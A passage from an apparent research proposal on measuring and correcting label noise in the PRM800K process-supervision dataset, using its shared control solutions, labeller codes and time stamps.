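To tell these effects apart, the team should train separate PRMs on majority votes and on soft labels for both the three-label and five-label sets, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Specialists from outside the labeller pool should write the answer key for the test solutions. Otherwise, a PRM would get credit for learning the labellers' shared mistakes. Besides best-of-N accuracy, the team should report how often each PRM passes a flawed solution that reaches the right answer.

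The comparison should also include a mixed approach, in which the researchers use 1,500 labellings on a crossed core to estimate error rates, then train on 13,500 solutions with one label each and a corrected loss. This would combine the broad coverage of single labels with some knowledge of how often they are wrong. It would fail if the error rates in the core differed much from those in the rest of the data, which would happen if the core contained too few persuasive errors.

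### What PRM800K could show now

Researchers could measure part of the noise without collecting new labels. Each record in PRM800K includes a code for the labeller, the time of submission and the total time spent. It also identifies the screening and quality-control solutions, which every labeller received, according to the dataset's documentation.

The screening solutions and the control problems from all ten rounds total between 130 and 230 problems, which would make a larger crossed core than the one proposed above. Labellers saw the control problems mixed in with their ordinary work, so they had less reason to take special care over them. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of these shared labels.

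Anyone measuring label noise with the control solutions should first count how many people labelled each one. According to the documentation, every labeller received them, but according to the paper, the team "randomly served them to labelers". If some labellers saw only a few, the design is linked rather than fully crossed, which would still be usable but would give less precise estimates.

Labelling stopped at the first negative label, so lenient labellers supplied more of the labels on late steps. A standard analysis of variance would not account for this selection. Researchers could instead compare where labellers marked the first error, or model each step as a pass or a stop. They should also analyse disagreements about whether a step makes progress separately from disagreements about whether it is sound.

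The other fields could help explain the disagreements. If labellers who disagree with the rest usually spent very little time on the solution, the likely cause is carelessness. If the same few labellers reject more steps throughout, they are probably stricter. If labellers who usually agree disagree about a step after all taking their time, the problem is probably the step or the rules. The time stamps would also show whether labellers became stricter or more lenient over the ten rounds.

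Labellers who failed the screening test never reached the main task, so including their screening labels would overstate the noise in the training data. Agreement among those who passed will look too high on the screening questions, because they were selected for their answers to them. The control problems from later rounds are a better guide, but the team removed people whose work had slipped, so the last rounds should show less noise than the first.

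Once researchers know how strict each labeller was on the shared solutions, they could check whether the same people also rejected more steps in the main dataset. If so, they could adjust the training labels for each labeller's strictness and retrain a PRM without collecting new labels.

The records don't include the marks that Lightman and colleagues gave the control solutions, so this analysis alone would measure how well labellers agreed, not how often they were right. A few specialists could mark those solutions again to provide reference answers. At half an hour per solution, one person would need between 65 and 115 hours to mark them all.
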